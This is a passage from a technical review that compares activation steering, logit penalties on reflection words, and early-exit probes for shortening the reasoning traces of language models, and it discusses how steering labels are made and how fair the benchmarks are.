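Yan and colleagues present the continuously adjustable strength of steering as an advantage over NoWait, which can only ban words outright. Other forms of word suppression can be adjusted too, since the penalty that Lotfi and colleagues tested has a variable strength and also works in reverse. A steering direction may still affect phrasings that no word list contains, which a later section examines.

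Directions transfer well between tasks. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, SEAL's direction from MATH problems raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's solve rate from 18.5% to 28.5%, while a direction from programming problems raised it to 23.8%. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the wider range of problems in MATH. Azizi and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.92 between their directions from MATH500 and GSM8K, and swapping the two lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points and added fewer than 100 tokens. Directions thus seem to capture more about how the model writes than about the subject.

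A direction can also be used to predict whether an answer is correct. Yan and colleagues recorded how far activations lie along the reflection direction when the thinking ends, and trained a classifier on these values. They report an AUROC of 0.85 for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, 0.77 for the Llama and only 0.56 for QwQ-32B. AUROC is the chance that a random correct answer gets a higher score than a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. A classifier trained on the last layer's activations had AUROCs of 0.72, 0.74 and 0.56.

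They infer that uncertainty triggers reflection. The classifier supports this only weakly, since it reads the activations after all the reflection is over and barely works on QwQ-32B, the strongest of the three models. Their second test is more direct. The Llama model's output probabilities had an average entropy of 0.73 in steps just before a reflection and 0.60 in other steps. The difference is real but moderate, and it can be measured from the output probabilities alone.

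Vitenko trained a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models in which one describes an activation in words and the other rebuilds the activation from the description. About 60% of the descriptions contained the word "answer" before paragraphs that open with doubt, compared with 22.5% before ordinary paragraphs. The model tends to start doubting once it has an answer. Trial answers, which require only text, suggest that this doubting achieves little. In 1,000 other traces, the answer was already right before 42.6% of the doubting paragraphs, and the check left it unchanged in 97% of those cases.

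### Larger models and harder problems

Most of these results come from QwQ-32B and from models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters distilled from DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025. VERS extends the evidence to a model with 235 billion parameters. Vitenko took 35 points in a single trace just before expressions of self-doubt, used the autoencoder to describe the activation at each point, and edited each description to predict that the solution would continue. He then rebuilt activations from the original and edited descriptions and used the average difference between them as the steering direction. He computed this direction in a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and transferred it to larger ones with a fitted linear map.

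| Qwen3 model | MATH: tokens saved | MATH: accuracy change | Competitions: tokens saved | Competitions: accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 30.2% | −2.1 | 14.1% | −7.0 |
| 8B | 31.9% | −0.1 | 11.1% | −3.2 |
| 30B | 30.2% | −0.6 | 11.6% | −5.4 |
| 235B | 35.1% | −0.8 | 22.5% | −5.6 |

The larger models solve nearly all of the 400 MATH problems without steering, so they can do without much of their reasoning. On 128 competition problems, VERS saves a smaller share of tokens and lowers accuracy more for every model. This casts doubt on the idea that reflection becomes redundant as models grow. It may be redundant only when the problems are easy for the model. SEAL also lost 4.3 points on the same competition problems with the smallest model, and saved only 3.7% of its tokens.

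Random vectors of the same strength mostly lengthened the output, so the savings depend on the vector's direction. A plain instruction to solve the problem concisely worked well too. On the full GSM8K test, it cut the smallest model's token use by 34.9% with almost no change in accuracy, while VERS cut it by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. On a set of 322 questions that included every one the model had previously failed, the instruction raised accuracy by 2.6 points, while VERS left it about the same.

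A better method would keep the checks that correct mistakes. Vitenko built a direction only from checks that had left a right answer unchanged, but it was almost identical to one built from checks that had corrected a wrong answer (cosine similarity 0.98 to 0.99). A probe could predict fairly well whether a useful check was about to start (AUROC 0.84). But switching the steering off when the probe predicted a useful check preserved no more accuracy than switching it off at random, and saved fewer tokens.

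Steering also has to be tuned for each model. VERS worked best at strengths from 0.75 to 1.5, depending on the model, and at a strength of 2 the largest model hit the token limit in 39% of its attempts. The smallest model switched into Chinese in 37% of its attempts at competition problems. Du and colleagues found no combination of layers and strength that suited every model, and steering too strongly made models repeat themselves endlessly. They recommend testing on a small set of questions first. Because steering changes the activations, outside researchers can do it only with open-weight models.

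## Where steering methods get their labels

To compute a steering direction, researchers need two groups of examples, such as steps that reflect and steps that don't. Most published methods use the text of the trace to sort steps into these groups, through a keyword, a judging model's label or a token count. Only a few methods do without labels from the trace, and most of those still rely on text somewhere. But the efficiency gains can't be credited to trace analysis alone, because a direction built from a crude word list can also suppress reflection that the list misses.

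### What marks the examples

Chen and colleagues wrote SEAL's rules after observing how traces are worded. The prefix rule matches steps that begin with "Wait" or "Alternatively", and the phrase rule matches steps that contain listed expressions such as "hold on" anywhere. For ReflCtrl, Yan and colleagues search each step for just four keywords.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, label traces with a language model instead of keywords. They first examined 100 traces by DeepSeek-R1 and 100 answers by GPT-4o, and listed six behaviours, including backtracking, expressing uncertainty and testing an example. GPT-4o then labelled the sentences in traces for 500 tasks. The direction for a behaviour is the average activation over the passages with that label, minus the average over the whole dataset.

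*Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models* (Chang, Lee and Wu, 2025) labels activations by the word appended to the prompt. Chang and colleagues gave two small models school mathematics problems with deliberately flawed solutions and appended one word to each solution. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model reached the right answer 39.7% of the time on average after "Wait", "Alternatively" or "Check", compared with 5.1% after "Answer", "Result" or "Output". The steering direction is the difference between the average activations at the two kinds of appended word. The reflection words came from six lists in earlier papers, all of which include "wait".

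Other methods label whole traces. *ThinkEdit* (2025) compares traces of more than 1,000 tokens with traces of fewer than 100. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2025) computes a direction from a single problem with one long and one short chain of thought. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025) pairs fast-thinking with slow-thinking responses, but uses only the first two steps of each fast one, partly so that the direction doesn't make the model stop too early. Azizi and colleagues use pairs of wordy and terse solutions, which they present as an advance on SEAL. SEAL's labels come from an automatic word search, although Azizi and colleagues describe them as manual. Both methods start from a judgement about how a good trace should read.

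A few methods get their labels from somewhere other than the trace. Sheng and colleagues use the difficulty levels that come with the MATH problems. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) compares a model's responses with its thinking mode on and off. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looks for directions that lower the entropy of the output probabilities. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026) trains a vector by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct final answers.

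All these methods need access to activations to compute a direction and apply it. The table shows what access the label itself requires.

| Method | What marks the examples | Access needed for the label |
|---|---|---|
| SEAL | Opening words and phrases | Text |
| ReflCtrl | Four keywords | Text |
| Venhoff and colleagues | GPT-4o's label for each sentence | Text |
| Chang and colleagues | Word appended to a flawed solution | Text |
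| *ThinkEdit* | Number of tokens in the trace | Text |
| Azizi and colleagues | Wordy or terse version of a solution | Text |
| *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* | Thinking mode on or off | None (a setting) |
| Sheng and colleagues | Difficulty level of the problem | None (supplied with the benchmark) |
| Zhang and colleagues, confidence direction | Entropy of the next token | Activations and output probabilities |
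| Sinii and colleagues | Correctness of the final answer | Text of the answer |

### How much the choice of words matters

Chen and colleagues tested SEAL's rules by recomputing the direction with only one of the two rules. They used the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model and always selected the most likely token. Each cell gives accuracy and average tokens.

| Rules for labelling | MATH500 | GSM8K | LiveCodeBench |
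|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 67.0%, 4,526 | 74.1%, 2,015 | 18.5%, 8,205 |
| Prefix rule only | 78.0%, 3,115 | 81.7%, 999 | 25.3%, 7,119 |
| Phrase rule only | 75.6%, 3,522 | 80.4%, 1,210 | 23.5%, 7,466 |
| Both rules | 78.0%, 3,153 | 82.0%, 999 | 28.5%, 6,923 |

On mathematics, the prefix rule, which checks only for two opening words, does as well as the full rules. On programming, the model solved about 13 more of the 400 problems with the full rules than with the prefix rule, though some of that gap may be chance. Perhaps more surprisingly, the phrase rule alone produced a direction that cut tokens on MATH500 by 22%, even though the rule labels some obvious reflections as execution, such as steps that open with "Wait" but contain none of the listed phrases.

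Yan and colleagues checked their keywords against labels from Qwen3-32B. They gave it 1,000 GSM8K traces by the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, four steps at a time, and it marked each step that starts a reflection. It labelled 28,413 steps in all.

| | Judge marks the step | Judge doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords mark the step | 2,899 | 1,577 |
| Keywords don't | 2,018 | 21,919 |

The keywords and the judge agree on 87.3% of steps, but a rule that never marked anything would agree with the judge on 82.7%. The judge confirmed 64.8% of the steps that the keywords marked (precision), and the keywords found 59.0% of the steps that the judge marked (recall).

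The judge and the keyword rule disagree partly because the judge marks only the first step of a reflection, while the keyword rule marks every step that contains a keyword. The keyword rule also misses some reflections, such as "Hold on, is that right?", which SEAL's phrase rule would have caught. The keywords marked only 15.8% of the steps in this audit, well below the reflection rates that Yan and colleagues report elsewhere for the same model on GSM8K. The audit may have covered an unusual set of steps or counted them differently, so its precision and recall are rough.

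Yan and colleagues then recomputed the direction from the judge's labels. They compared the two versions at 64 places in the network, and the cosine similarity averaged 0.81, ranging from 0.71 to 0.94. The next table compares steering with each version and with the keyword direction at double strength. Each cell again gives accuracy and tokens.

| Labels | Strength λ | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
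| Keywords | −0.48 | 89.5%, 1,033 | 84.5%, 3,124 |
| Judge | −0.48 | 88.6%, 1,041 | 82.9%, 2,765 |
| Keywords | −0.96 | 88.3%, 821 | 82.1%, 2,738 |

Yan and colleagues call the two versions equivalent, which is roughly right for GSM8K. On MATH500, the judge's direction saved another 359 tokens and lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. This result is close to that of the keyword direction at double strength, so the two versions may offer much the same trade-off on this benchmark at different strengths.

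Some arithmetic shows why bad labels do so little harm. Let r be the average activation of real reflections and n the average of all other steps, and suppose the judge is always right. About 65% of the steps with a keyword are real reflections, and so are about 8% of those without one (2,018 of 23,937). If the mistakes are random, the averages of the two groups and their difference are:

- With a keyword: 0.65r + 0.35n
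- Without a keyword: 0.08r + 0.92n
- Difference: 0.57(r − n)

Random mistakes therefore shorten the direction without turning it, and a greater steering strength can compensate. By this estimate, the keyword direction would need a strength of about −0.85 to match the judge's direction at −0.48. That fits the MATH500 results fairly well but not the GSM8K results. The mistakes are not entirely random, or the cosine similarity would be closer to 1.

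The audit shows that ReflCtrl does not depend on its particular four keywords, but it can't show that the method would work without reading traces, because both labellers read the text.

### Marked steps that don't recur

A step that contains the right keyword can still be a poor example, because a model sometimes writes "Wait" at a point where it would usually have carried on. In *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens, using 541 steps that keywords had marked as reflection or transition in a 1.5-billion-parameter model's traces. They cut each trace just before the marked step and let the model continue 10 times.

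The behaviour never reappeared at 292 of these points. It appeared in at least 8 of 10 continuations at only 36 points (6.7%), and the average rate was 16.7%. Zhuang and colleagues conclude that most keyword matches don't reflect a genuine commitment by the model. This is a bit strong, since a reflection that had a one-in-six chance of appearing is still a reflection once the model writes it. But such a reflection is a weak example, because the activation at that point mostly resembles that of a model about to continue without reflecting.

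They therefore built a direction from the 36 stable points alone. With responses limited to 1,024 tokens, SEAL's direction scored 42.6% on MATH500 and the filtered one scored 49.6%. Five directions built from random sets of the same size averaged 42.5%, so the improvement comes from which points they kept, not from using fewer. They chose the cut-off of 8 in 10 based on its score on these same problems, which probably inflates the result slightly.

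The filter needs only the text of the model's continuations, at most about 700,000 tokens. Zhuang and colleagues also tried using activations to remove the part of the direction that encodes the subject of the question. That raised SEAL's score by 1.6 points, while the filter raised it by 7.0. So in this study, the larger improvement to an internal method came from better trace analysis.

Their main test allowed 4,096 tokens and used both corrections.

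| Method | Accuracy | Words per response | Reflection keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 60.8% | 1,547 | 39.1 |
| Prompt asking for less reflection | 67.2% | 1,116 | 24.3 |
| Direction computed from that prompt | 61.0% | 1,604 | 39.4 |
| SEAL | 73.4% | 1,103 | 10.3 |
| Both corrections | 78.4% | 1,008 | 10.7 |

The accuracy gains would probably be smaller without the low token limit, which favours short responses. The direction computed from the prompt had almost no effect. Zhuang and colleagues take this as evidence that reflection is hard to control by prompting and that labels have to come from traces. But the prompt itself made responses 28% shorter, almost as short as SEAL's. Du and colleagues obtained a working direction from requests for long and short reasoning, so the failure may be specific to this prompt.

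### Three kinds of dependence on text

A steering method can depend on text in three separate ways.

- **Text chooses the behaviour.** Someone reads traces and decides that reflection, or length, is worth reducing.
- **Text marks the examples.** A keyword, label or token count sorts the steps or traces into groups.
- **Text scores the result.** The researchers judge the method by what the steered model writes.

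SEAL has all three. Yan and colleagues' audit changed only how text marks the examples, and left the choice of behaviour as it was.

Every efficiency claim requires a token count and a check of the final answer, so their use in scoring is little evidence of where a method came from. A score that counts reflection words or steps also assumes that the words track something useful. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* reports a counterexample, in which adding a steering direction at half strength to an 8-billion-parameter model with thinking switched off raised the number of reflection words per response on AIME problems from 1.9 to 12.4. A version of the model trained by reinforcement learning wrote about as many, 12.4 to 13.6, but solved 43% of the problems, compared with 29% for the steered model.

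Venhoff and colleagues use GPT-4o to label both the examples and the text used for scoring. They score a direction by how much it changes the share of text labelled as showing the behaviour. A direction that changed only the phrasing that GPT-4o labels as backtracking would therefore score well, even if the underlying reasoning stayed the same.

### Methods without labels from the trace

The steering vectors that Sinii and colleagues trained depend least on text. The researchers start with a vector of zeros at one layer, keep the rest of the network fixed, and adjust the vector to make correct answers more likely. Nobody names a behaviour or marks a step, and the only text the method uses is the final answer.

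Part of the gain from training in Qwen2.5-Math-7B came from changing the response's opening word. The vector at the last layer closed more than half the gap between the original model and a fully trained one. Sinii and colleagues found that this vector boosted the token "To" most, mostly as the first word of the response. Adding "To" to the end of each prompt raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. Studying the model's internals thus led to a text edit that anyone could use, though the aim was to improve accuracy, not to shorten traces. A reward that also falls with length could presumably train a vector to save tokens, but it would rely on the token count that developers already use.

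Zhang and colleagues' confidence direction targets the model's hesitation more directly. They train a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into candidate directions, without any labels, and score each candidate by how much it lowers the entropy of the next token. On AIME 2025, the chosen direction cut the average number of reflection steps from 90.5 to 33.8 and backtracking steps from 35.5 to 5.9. The model solved six of the 30 problems instead of seven. They also picked a reflection direction from the same candidates with the help of GPT-5's labels, and at its strongest setting this left 58.6 reflection steps. The two directions' steering strengths may not be comparable, but the one chosen without reflection labels clearly reduced reflection a good deal.

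Sheng and colleagues avoid trace labels in another way, by recording the model's activations before it writes any of its trace. Their labels are the problems' difficulty levels, which people assigned without reading a reasoning model's output. The earlier observation that models write longer traces for harder problems led them to look for a direction that represents difficulty.

Steering can also target length without classifying steps by function. *Don't Overthink It* describes a "Thinking Progress Vector", based on internal signals of how far the model is through its reasoning. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) steers towards a region of activation space associated with ending the reasoning. At strengths up to 0.4, this changed reasoning length but changed accuracy by only about 1%. Above roughly 0.8, the model began to repeat itself.

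*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) groups sentences by their activations instead of choosing behaviours in advance. The researchers set the number of groups, and the method forms the groups. Someone still has to read the sentences in a group to know what behaviour they show and whether a model could manage with less of it.

| Source of the direction | Text chooses the behaviour | Text marks the examples | Text scores the result |
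|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords (SEAL, ReflCtrl) | Yes | Yes | Tokens, answers, reflection counts |
| Problem difficulty | Yes, through trace length | No | Tokens, answers |
| Thinking mode on or off | No | No | Tokens, answers, reflection words |
| Low entropy | No | No | Tokens, answers, reflection counts |
| Reinforcement learning | No | Final answer only | Answers |

Finding a direction that changes how much a model reflects does not strictly require text labels. Most methods use them, perhaps mainly because they are easy to produce.

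### From labels to credit

The argument for crediting trace analysis is that the important discovery came from reading traces. Chen and colleagues knew which steps they wanted to reduce before they averaged any activations, and Venhoff and colleagues had a list of behaviours. Anyone with SEAL's prefix rule could have lowered the scores of "Wait" and "Alternatively" without using the network's activations. Zhuang and colleagues' filter strengthens this argument because even refining the direction relied mostly on text.

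However, a label does not fully determine what the direction built from it will do. The keyword "Wait" helps locate a group of activations, and their average may capture what reflections have in common, including those with no keyword. The arithmetic for ReflCtrl shows how this could happen even when about a third of the labels are wrong. Chen and colleagues also report that SEAL made reworded reflections rarer, whereas penalizing the listed words made them more common.

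Chang and colleagues tested whether a direction can be used to find words beyond those that produced it by searching each model's vocabulary for other words whose activations point the same way. In the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, they found "Oops", which is in none of the six earlier lists. When they appended it to the flawed solutions, the model got 70.3% right, compared with 58.7% for "Wait" and 68.4% for "Alternatively".

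The same search in the Qwen model returned "However", but also "Then", which expresses no doubt and worked slightly better (46.2% against 45.0%). The direction may therefore separate continuing from answering at once, rather than reflection from its absence. A simpler search that compared only the words' input vectors, before any layer had processed them, also found some effective words, including "Furthermore" in Gemma. These were small models correcting someone else's mistakes, so the results may not carry over to a reasoning model checking its own work.

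Using text to label the training examples therefore does not show that the efficiency gain comes from text analysis. But a steering direction that covers phrasings missing from a word list does not necessarily save more tokens than a text method could, because people can lengthen the list or have a judging model find the missing phrasings. For example, "hold on" was not among ReflCtrl's four keywords but was already on SEAL's list.

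SEAL and ReflCtrl use labels that come from reading traces, so trace reading was necessary for their gains. How much the activations added can't be determined from the labels, since a gain may require both trace reading and activations. Measuring the activations' contribution requires comparing each method's savings with those of a text-only method that uses the same labels.

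## Steering and word suppression on the same models

The keywords that SEAL uses to label steps can also serve as the word list for a logit penalty, so the two methods can be compared on the same models and problems. In SEAL's own tests on distilled models, the penalty achieves at least about three quarters of SEAL's token savings, but SEAL is usually more accurate. A later test by a different researcher found that a well-placed word ban saved more tokens than SEAL but fewer than a newer steering method.

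### SEAL against a logit penalty

Chen and colleagues penalized words that signal reflection or transition, such as "wait" and "alternatively". They tried lowering these words' logits by 1, 3, 10 and 20, and 3 usually worked best. The table gives accuracy and average tokens on MATH500. The last column gives the penalty's token saving as a percentage of SEAL's. In the top row, the penalty saves 1,186 tokens (4,526 − 3,340) and SEAL saves 1,372 (4,526 − 3,154), which gives 86%.

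| Model | Choice of tokens | Unmodified | Penalty | SEAL | Share of SEAL's saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | Most likely | 67.0%, 4,526 | 76.6%, 3,340 | 78.0%, 3,154 | 86% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | Most likely | 85.8%, 3,389 | 87.4%, 2,807 | 89.4%, 2,661 | 80% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Most likely | 90.4%, 2,113 | 89.4%, 1,966 | 91.0%, 1,716 | 37% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | Sampled | 79.9%, 4,021 | 80.3%, 3,218 | 81.6%, 2,976 | 77% |
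| Distilled Qwen 7B | Sampled | 89.7%, 3,334 | 90.3%, 2,831 | 91.3%, 2,695 | 79% |
| QwQ-32B | Sampled | 91.1%, 3,650 | 92.1%, 3,150 | 92.5%, 3,160 | 102% |

The jump from 37% to 102% in the largest model is probably due to both the change in sampling and a change of model, which seems to have happened at the same time. The unmodified length of 3,650 tokens is close to the 3,786 that Yan and colleagues measured for QwQ-32B, the successor to the preview version. The sampled results are the better guide to practice, since small models can get stuck repeating themselves without sampling.

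The next table covers school mathematics (GSM8K) and programming (LiveCodeBench).

| Benchmark | Model | Unmodified | Penalty | SEAL | Share of SEAL's saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, most likely token | Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 74.1%, 2,015 | 78.3%, 1,100 | 82.0%, 999 | 90% |
| | Distilled Qwen 7B | 88.0%, 1,142 | 88.6%, 885 | 88.4%, 811 | 78% |
| | QwQ-32B-Preview | 95.4%, 698 | 95.0%, 644 | 95.7%, 525 | 31% |
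| LiveCodeBench, most likely token | Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 18.5%, 8,205 | 25.8%, 7,050 | 28.5%, 6,923 | 90% |
| | Distilled Qwen 7B | 44.5%, 6,856 | 46.3%, 6,065 | 51.7%, 5,974 | 90% |
| | QwQ-32B-Preview | 62.5%, 6,016 | 63.0%, 5,847 | 63.5%, 5,309 | 24% |
| LiveCodeBench, sampled | Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 29.6%, 7,639 | 28.2%, 6,755 | 32.2%, 6,468 | 75% |
| | Distilled Qwen 7B | 49.7%, 6,609 | 53.8%, 5,895 | 56.3%, 5,871 | 97% |
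| | QwQ-32B | 76.2%, 5,610 | 81.5%, 5,169 | 82.8%, 4,959 | 68% |

SEAL beats the penalty on both accuracy and tokens in 13 of the 15 rows, and falls short in the other two by only 0.2 points and 10 tokens. Many of the individual gaps could be due to chance (one point on MATH500 is five problems), and the rows are not independent because they share models and problems, but the pattern is too consistent to dismiss.

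However, the extra saving is small. With sampling, SEAL shortens traces by at most 6 percentage points more than the penalty does, and its accuracy is 0.4 to 4.0 points higher. The extra saving at equal accuracy could be somewhat larger if stronger steering can trade that accuracy advantage for shorter traces.

SEAL's lead is wider on hard problems. On the MATH500 problems of difficulty level 4 or 5, the penalty saves 72% as much as SEAL in both distilled models. SEAL's accuracy lead on these problems is 4.6 points for the smaller model, compared with 1.4 on the full benchmark, and 3.1 points for the larger, compared with 2.0.

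SEAL's penalty and its full labelling rules don't use quite the same words, because the rules also search for phrases. The version of SEAL that labels steps only by whether they open with "Wait" or "Alternatively" is a closer match to the penalty. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this version was more accurate and used fewer tokens than the penalty on MATH500 and GSM8K, but was slightly less accurate and used slightly more tokens on LiveCodeBench. So when both methods started from roughly the same words, using the activations helped a little on mathematics and not at all on programming.

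### ReflCtrl against NoWait

Yan and colleagues compared ReflCtrl with NoWait on GSM8K and MATH500, using distilled models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. NoWait gives one accuracy and one token count for each model and benchmark, while ReflCtrl gives a curve as the steering strength varies. In all four cases, ReflCtrl lost less accuracy at a similar number of tokens. Yan and colleagues plotted these results without listing the numbers, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

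The choice of models favours steering, because both are distilled and NoWait's largest losses came in distilled models. Yan and colleagues steered QwQ-32B, which tolerates NoWait better, in their main experiments but left it out of this comparison. ReflCtrl evidently does better than an outright word ban in models that tolerate the ban badly, but this does not establish whether it would do better than a mild penalty on a few words.

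### A later test on Qwen3

In November 2026, Vitenko tested both steering and word suppression on Qwen3-1.7B, using the same 400 MATH problems and sampling four answers to each. Vitenko developed neither SEAL nor NoWait, but the comparison isn't fully neutral because it also includes Vitenko's own steering method, VERS.

The word bans in this test cover 36 token variants of eight openings such as "Wait", "But" and "Maybe". These tokens begin 96.2% of the model's doubting paragraphs. One version of the ban applies everywhere, while the other applies only to the first token of a paragraph, from the 256th token on, so it acts at the same places as VERS.

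| Method | Tokens saved | Accuracy change (points) | Marked doubts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL, default strength | 16.4% | −1.06 | 66.3% |
| SEAL, tuned strength | 18.6% | −1.75 | 82.5% |
| Ban at paragraph openings | 24.8% | −2.62 | 88.5% |
| Ban everywhere | 30.5% | −5.06 | 99.1% |
| VERS, half strength | 29.8% | −1.62 | 83.0% |
| VERS, full strength | 32.2% | −3.12 | 89.9% |
| DEER | 37.6% | −2.94 | 47.3% |

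Here the word ban at paragraph openings saved a third more tokens than tuned SEAL, reversing the order of token savings in SEAL's own tests. The ban also lost more accuracy, but the uncertainty ranges of the two losses overlap widely.

Half-strength VERS saved 5.0% more of the unmodified length than the same ban (95% interval 1.7% to 8.4%), or 274 tokens out of 5,520, and its accuracy was 1.0 point higher (−0.4 to +2.4). This is probably the best available evidence that steering saves more tokens than word suppression. DEER, which doesn't read activations, saved more than any of the other methods.

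The advantage did not hold on 128 competition problems. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the ban at paragraph openings reduced tokens by 12.6% and accuracy by 6.5 points, both slightly smaller reductions than with full-strength VERS. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the ban saved 13.1% of tokens and lost 2.6 points, a slightly larger saving and a slightly smaller loss than with VERS. SEAL lost slightly less accuracy on the larger model, 2.1 points, but saved only 6.3% of tokens.

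### How fair the comparisons are

Developers of steering methods ran all of these tests, and they had more reason to tune steering than to tune its rivals. Chen and colleagues tried only four penalty strengths, with none between 3 and 10. They also report only one accuracy and one token count per method, and the two methods match exactly on neither. Varying the strength of both methods would have given two curves of accuracy against tokens to compare. However, they picked the penalty strength that gave the best results, which favors the penalty, and they chose SEAL's layer and strength from similar trials.

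SEAL's penalty was not an especially weak baseline, since it shortened traces more than a penalty on a much longer word list did. Lotfi and colleagues penalized 50 hesitation words, which shortened MATH500 traces by about 13%, 10% and 11% for the distilled 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models and QwQ-32B at full precision. SEAL's penalty with sampling shortened the corresponding traces by 20%, 15% and 14%. The longer list lacks the paragraph-opening form of "Wait", which may explain why it saved less.

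Where words are suppressed matters more than how many are on the list. In Vitenko's test, banning words only at paragraph openings kept about four fifths of the ban's saving and roughly halved its accuracy loss. NoWait has no such restriction, and apparently neither does the penalty that SEAL is compared with. SEAL itself acts only between steps, so part of its lead over the penalty could come from where it acts rather than from its use of activations.

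SEAL and ReflCtrl were not compared with a prompt asking for brevity, another text-only method. Vitenko found that on MATH500, such a prompt reduced Qwen3-1.7B's token use by 23.9% and its accuracy by 1.75 points. Steering with a direction built from averages, much like SEAL's, reduced them by 20.1% and 1.45 points. On this evidence, an ordinary steering direction works about as well as a one-line instruction.

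CALM, which suppresses words only after trial answers agree, appeared too late to be included in SEAL or ReflCtrl. Liu and colleagues report that its hard version cut the distilled 7-billion-parameter model's token use on MATH500 by 26.1%, with accuracy almost unchanged at 92.3%. SEAL cut the same model's token use by 19% in its own sampled test. The unmodified traces averaged 3,847 tokens in one study and 3,334 in the other, so we can't tell from these percentages which method is better. CALM's main comparisons are with early-exit methods, not steering.

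Newer steering papers have not closed this gap. *Reflection Steering*, from August 2026, reports a 21.8% saving on MATH500 for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with a 0.1-point drop in accuracy. It compares its method with ReflCtrl and another steering method, CREST, at their default settings. It also discusses a method that suppresses trigger words according to the model's confidence, but doesn't test it.

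The comparisons may also understate what steering can do. Zhuang and colleagues built a filtered direction that scored higher than SEAL's, and steering might have done better against the penalty if Chen and colleagues had used that direction.

### Why the methods overlap

Let h be the last activation and W the fixed table that converts it into logits. If steering adds a vector v to h, the logits become:

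- W(h + v) = Wh + Wv

The term Wv adds a fixed number to each token's logit, whatever the text, and so does a logit penalty. The toy network described at the start had the rows (1, 0) for "Wait", (0, 1) for "So" and (1, −2) for "Alternatively". Adding (−2, 0) to its activation changes the three logits by −2, 0 and −2, which is the same as a penalty of 2 on "Wait" and "Alternatively".

The reverse doesn't always work. In this network, the only vector that lowers "Wait" by 2 and leaves "So" unchanged is (−2, 0), which also lowers "Alternatively". Real activations contain a few thousand numbers, while the vocabulary has a hundred thousand tokens or more, so a vector can't set each token's score separately. The scores of tokens with similar rows change together. This may be how a direction built from "Wait" also affects "Hmm", and it could also affect words that nobody meant to suppress.

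Real networks also rescale the activation before the final multiplication, so the change in the scores isn't exactly constant. Sinii and colleagues left out this step when they identified the words their trained last-layer vector favoured. In a Llama model, the vector favoured "Step" as the opening word. When the model always took the most likely token, appending "Step" to the prompt worked better than the vector. They suggest that the vector also disturbs later parts of the response, since it is applied regardless of position.

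A vector added at an earlier layer passes through further layers, which combine it with the text so far. SEAL adds its vector at layer 20 of 28 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, so it might lower the score of "Wait" after a completed calculation but have little effect after an unfinished one. Sinii and colleagues tested the effect of this further processing on a vector trained at the second-to-last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The vector raised accuracy less when they added it after the last layer's calculations, where it could act only as a bias on word scores, than when it passed through that layer. Their vectors were trained to raise accuracy, and further processing may contribute a different share of the effect for a reflection direction.

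Mid-network directions can still resemble word lists. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) compared trained vectors in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the rows of the output table. The closest tokens at layer 17 were words about checking steps and validating results, and those at layer 30 were linking words such as "because" and "however". Penalizing those words would presumably reproduce part of each vector's effect.

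Steering does not, however, work best in the layers closest to the output. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Yan and colleagues found the strongest activity along the reflection direction in the last layer, and they suggest that this layer directly controls words like "wait". Yet ReflCtrl preserved accuracy best when it skipped the first six and last six layers. Chen and colleagues likewise got the best results from middle to late layers. If steering were only an indirect way to penalize certain words, it should have worked just as well in the last layer.

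### Reworded reflections

Chen and colleagues also counted reflection and transition steps that avoid the penalized words, such as those with "let me double-check" or "another approach is". These steps became more common under the penalty and much rarer under SEAL. This fits the arithmetic above, since a penalty shifts the probability of "Wait" to the next most likely opening, while a steering vector can make many related openings less likely at once.

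This count is good evidence that SEAL affects more than its keywords. But the rewording can't have cancelled most of the penalty's effect, because the distilled models' penalized traces were still nearly as short as SEAL's.

Steered models also check their work using unlisted words. In Vitenko's example, Qwen3-1.7B correctly finds the area of an ellipse under every method. The unmodified trace has 3,682 tokens and 13 paragraphs with an English doubt marker. The ban at paragraph openings and half-strength VERS both remove these markers, so an English keyword count would be the same for both traces. However, with the ban the model goes on checking in Chinese and uses 3,147 tokens, while with VERS one unmarked check remains and the trace takes 2,603 tokens.

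Methods that remove similar amounts of hesitation can also save different numbers of tokens. In an earlier test on 150 problems, Vitenko steered with the VERS direction and with one built from averages, and both removed about 90% of the marked doubts. The VERS direction shortened the median thinking by 55%, and the other by 27%. Some of steering's advantage over word suppression may therefore come from making ordinary steps terser rather than from catching reflections that a word list misses.

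## Reading hidden states to stop early

Unlike steering and word suppression, which change how a model writes, early exit only changes when it stops thinking. The stopping point can be set by a probe that estimates from the model's activations whether its current answer is right. Probes have cut token use by about a fifth to two thirds, usually with small losses of accuracy. Rules that use only trial answers or output probabilities have often saved similar amounts. Activations may still hold useful information that the text lacks, but most studies that report this compared the probe with a weak text-based predictor.

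### Training a probe on intermediate answers

A long trace often contains several answers before the final one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained a probe to judge each of them:

1. Split the trace into paragraphs, and start a new chunk wherever a paragraph contains a keyword such as "wait", "double-check" or "alternatively".
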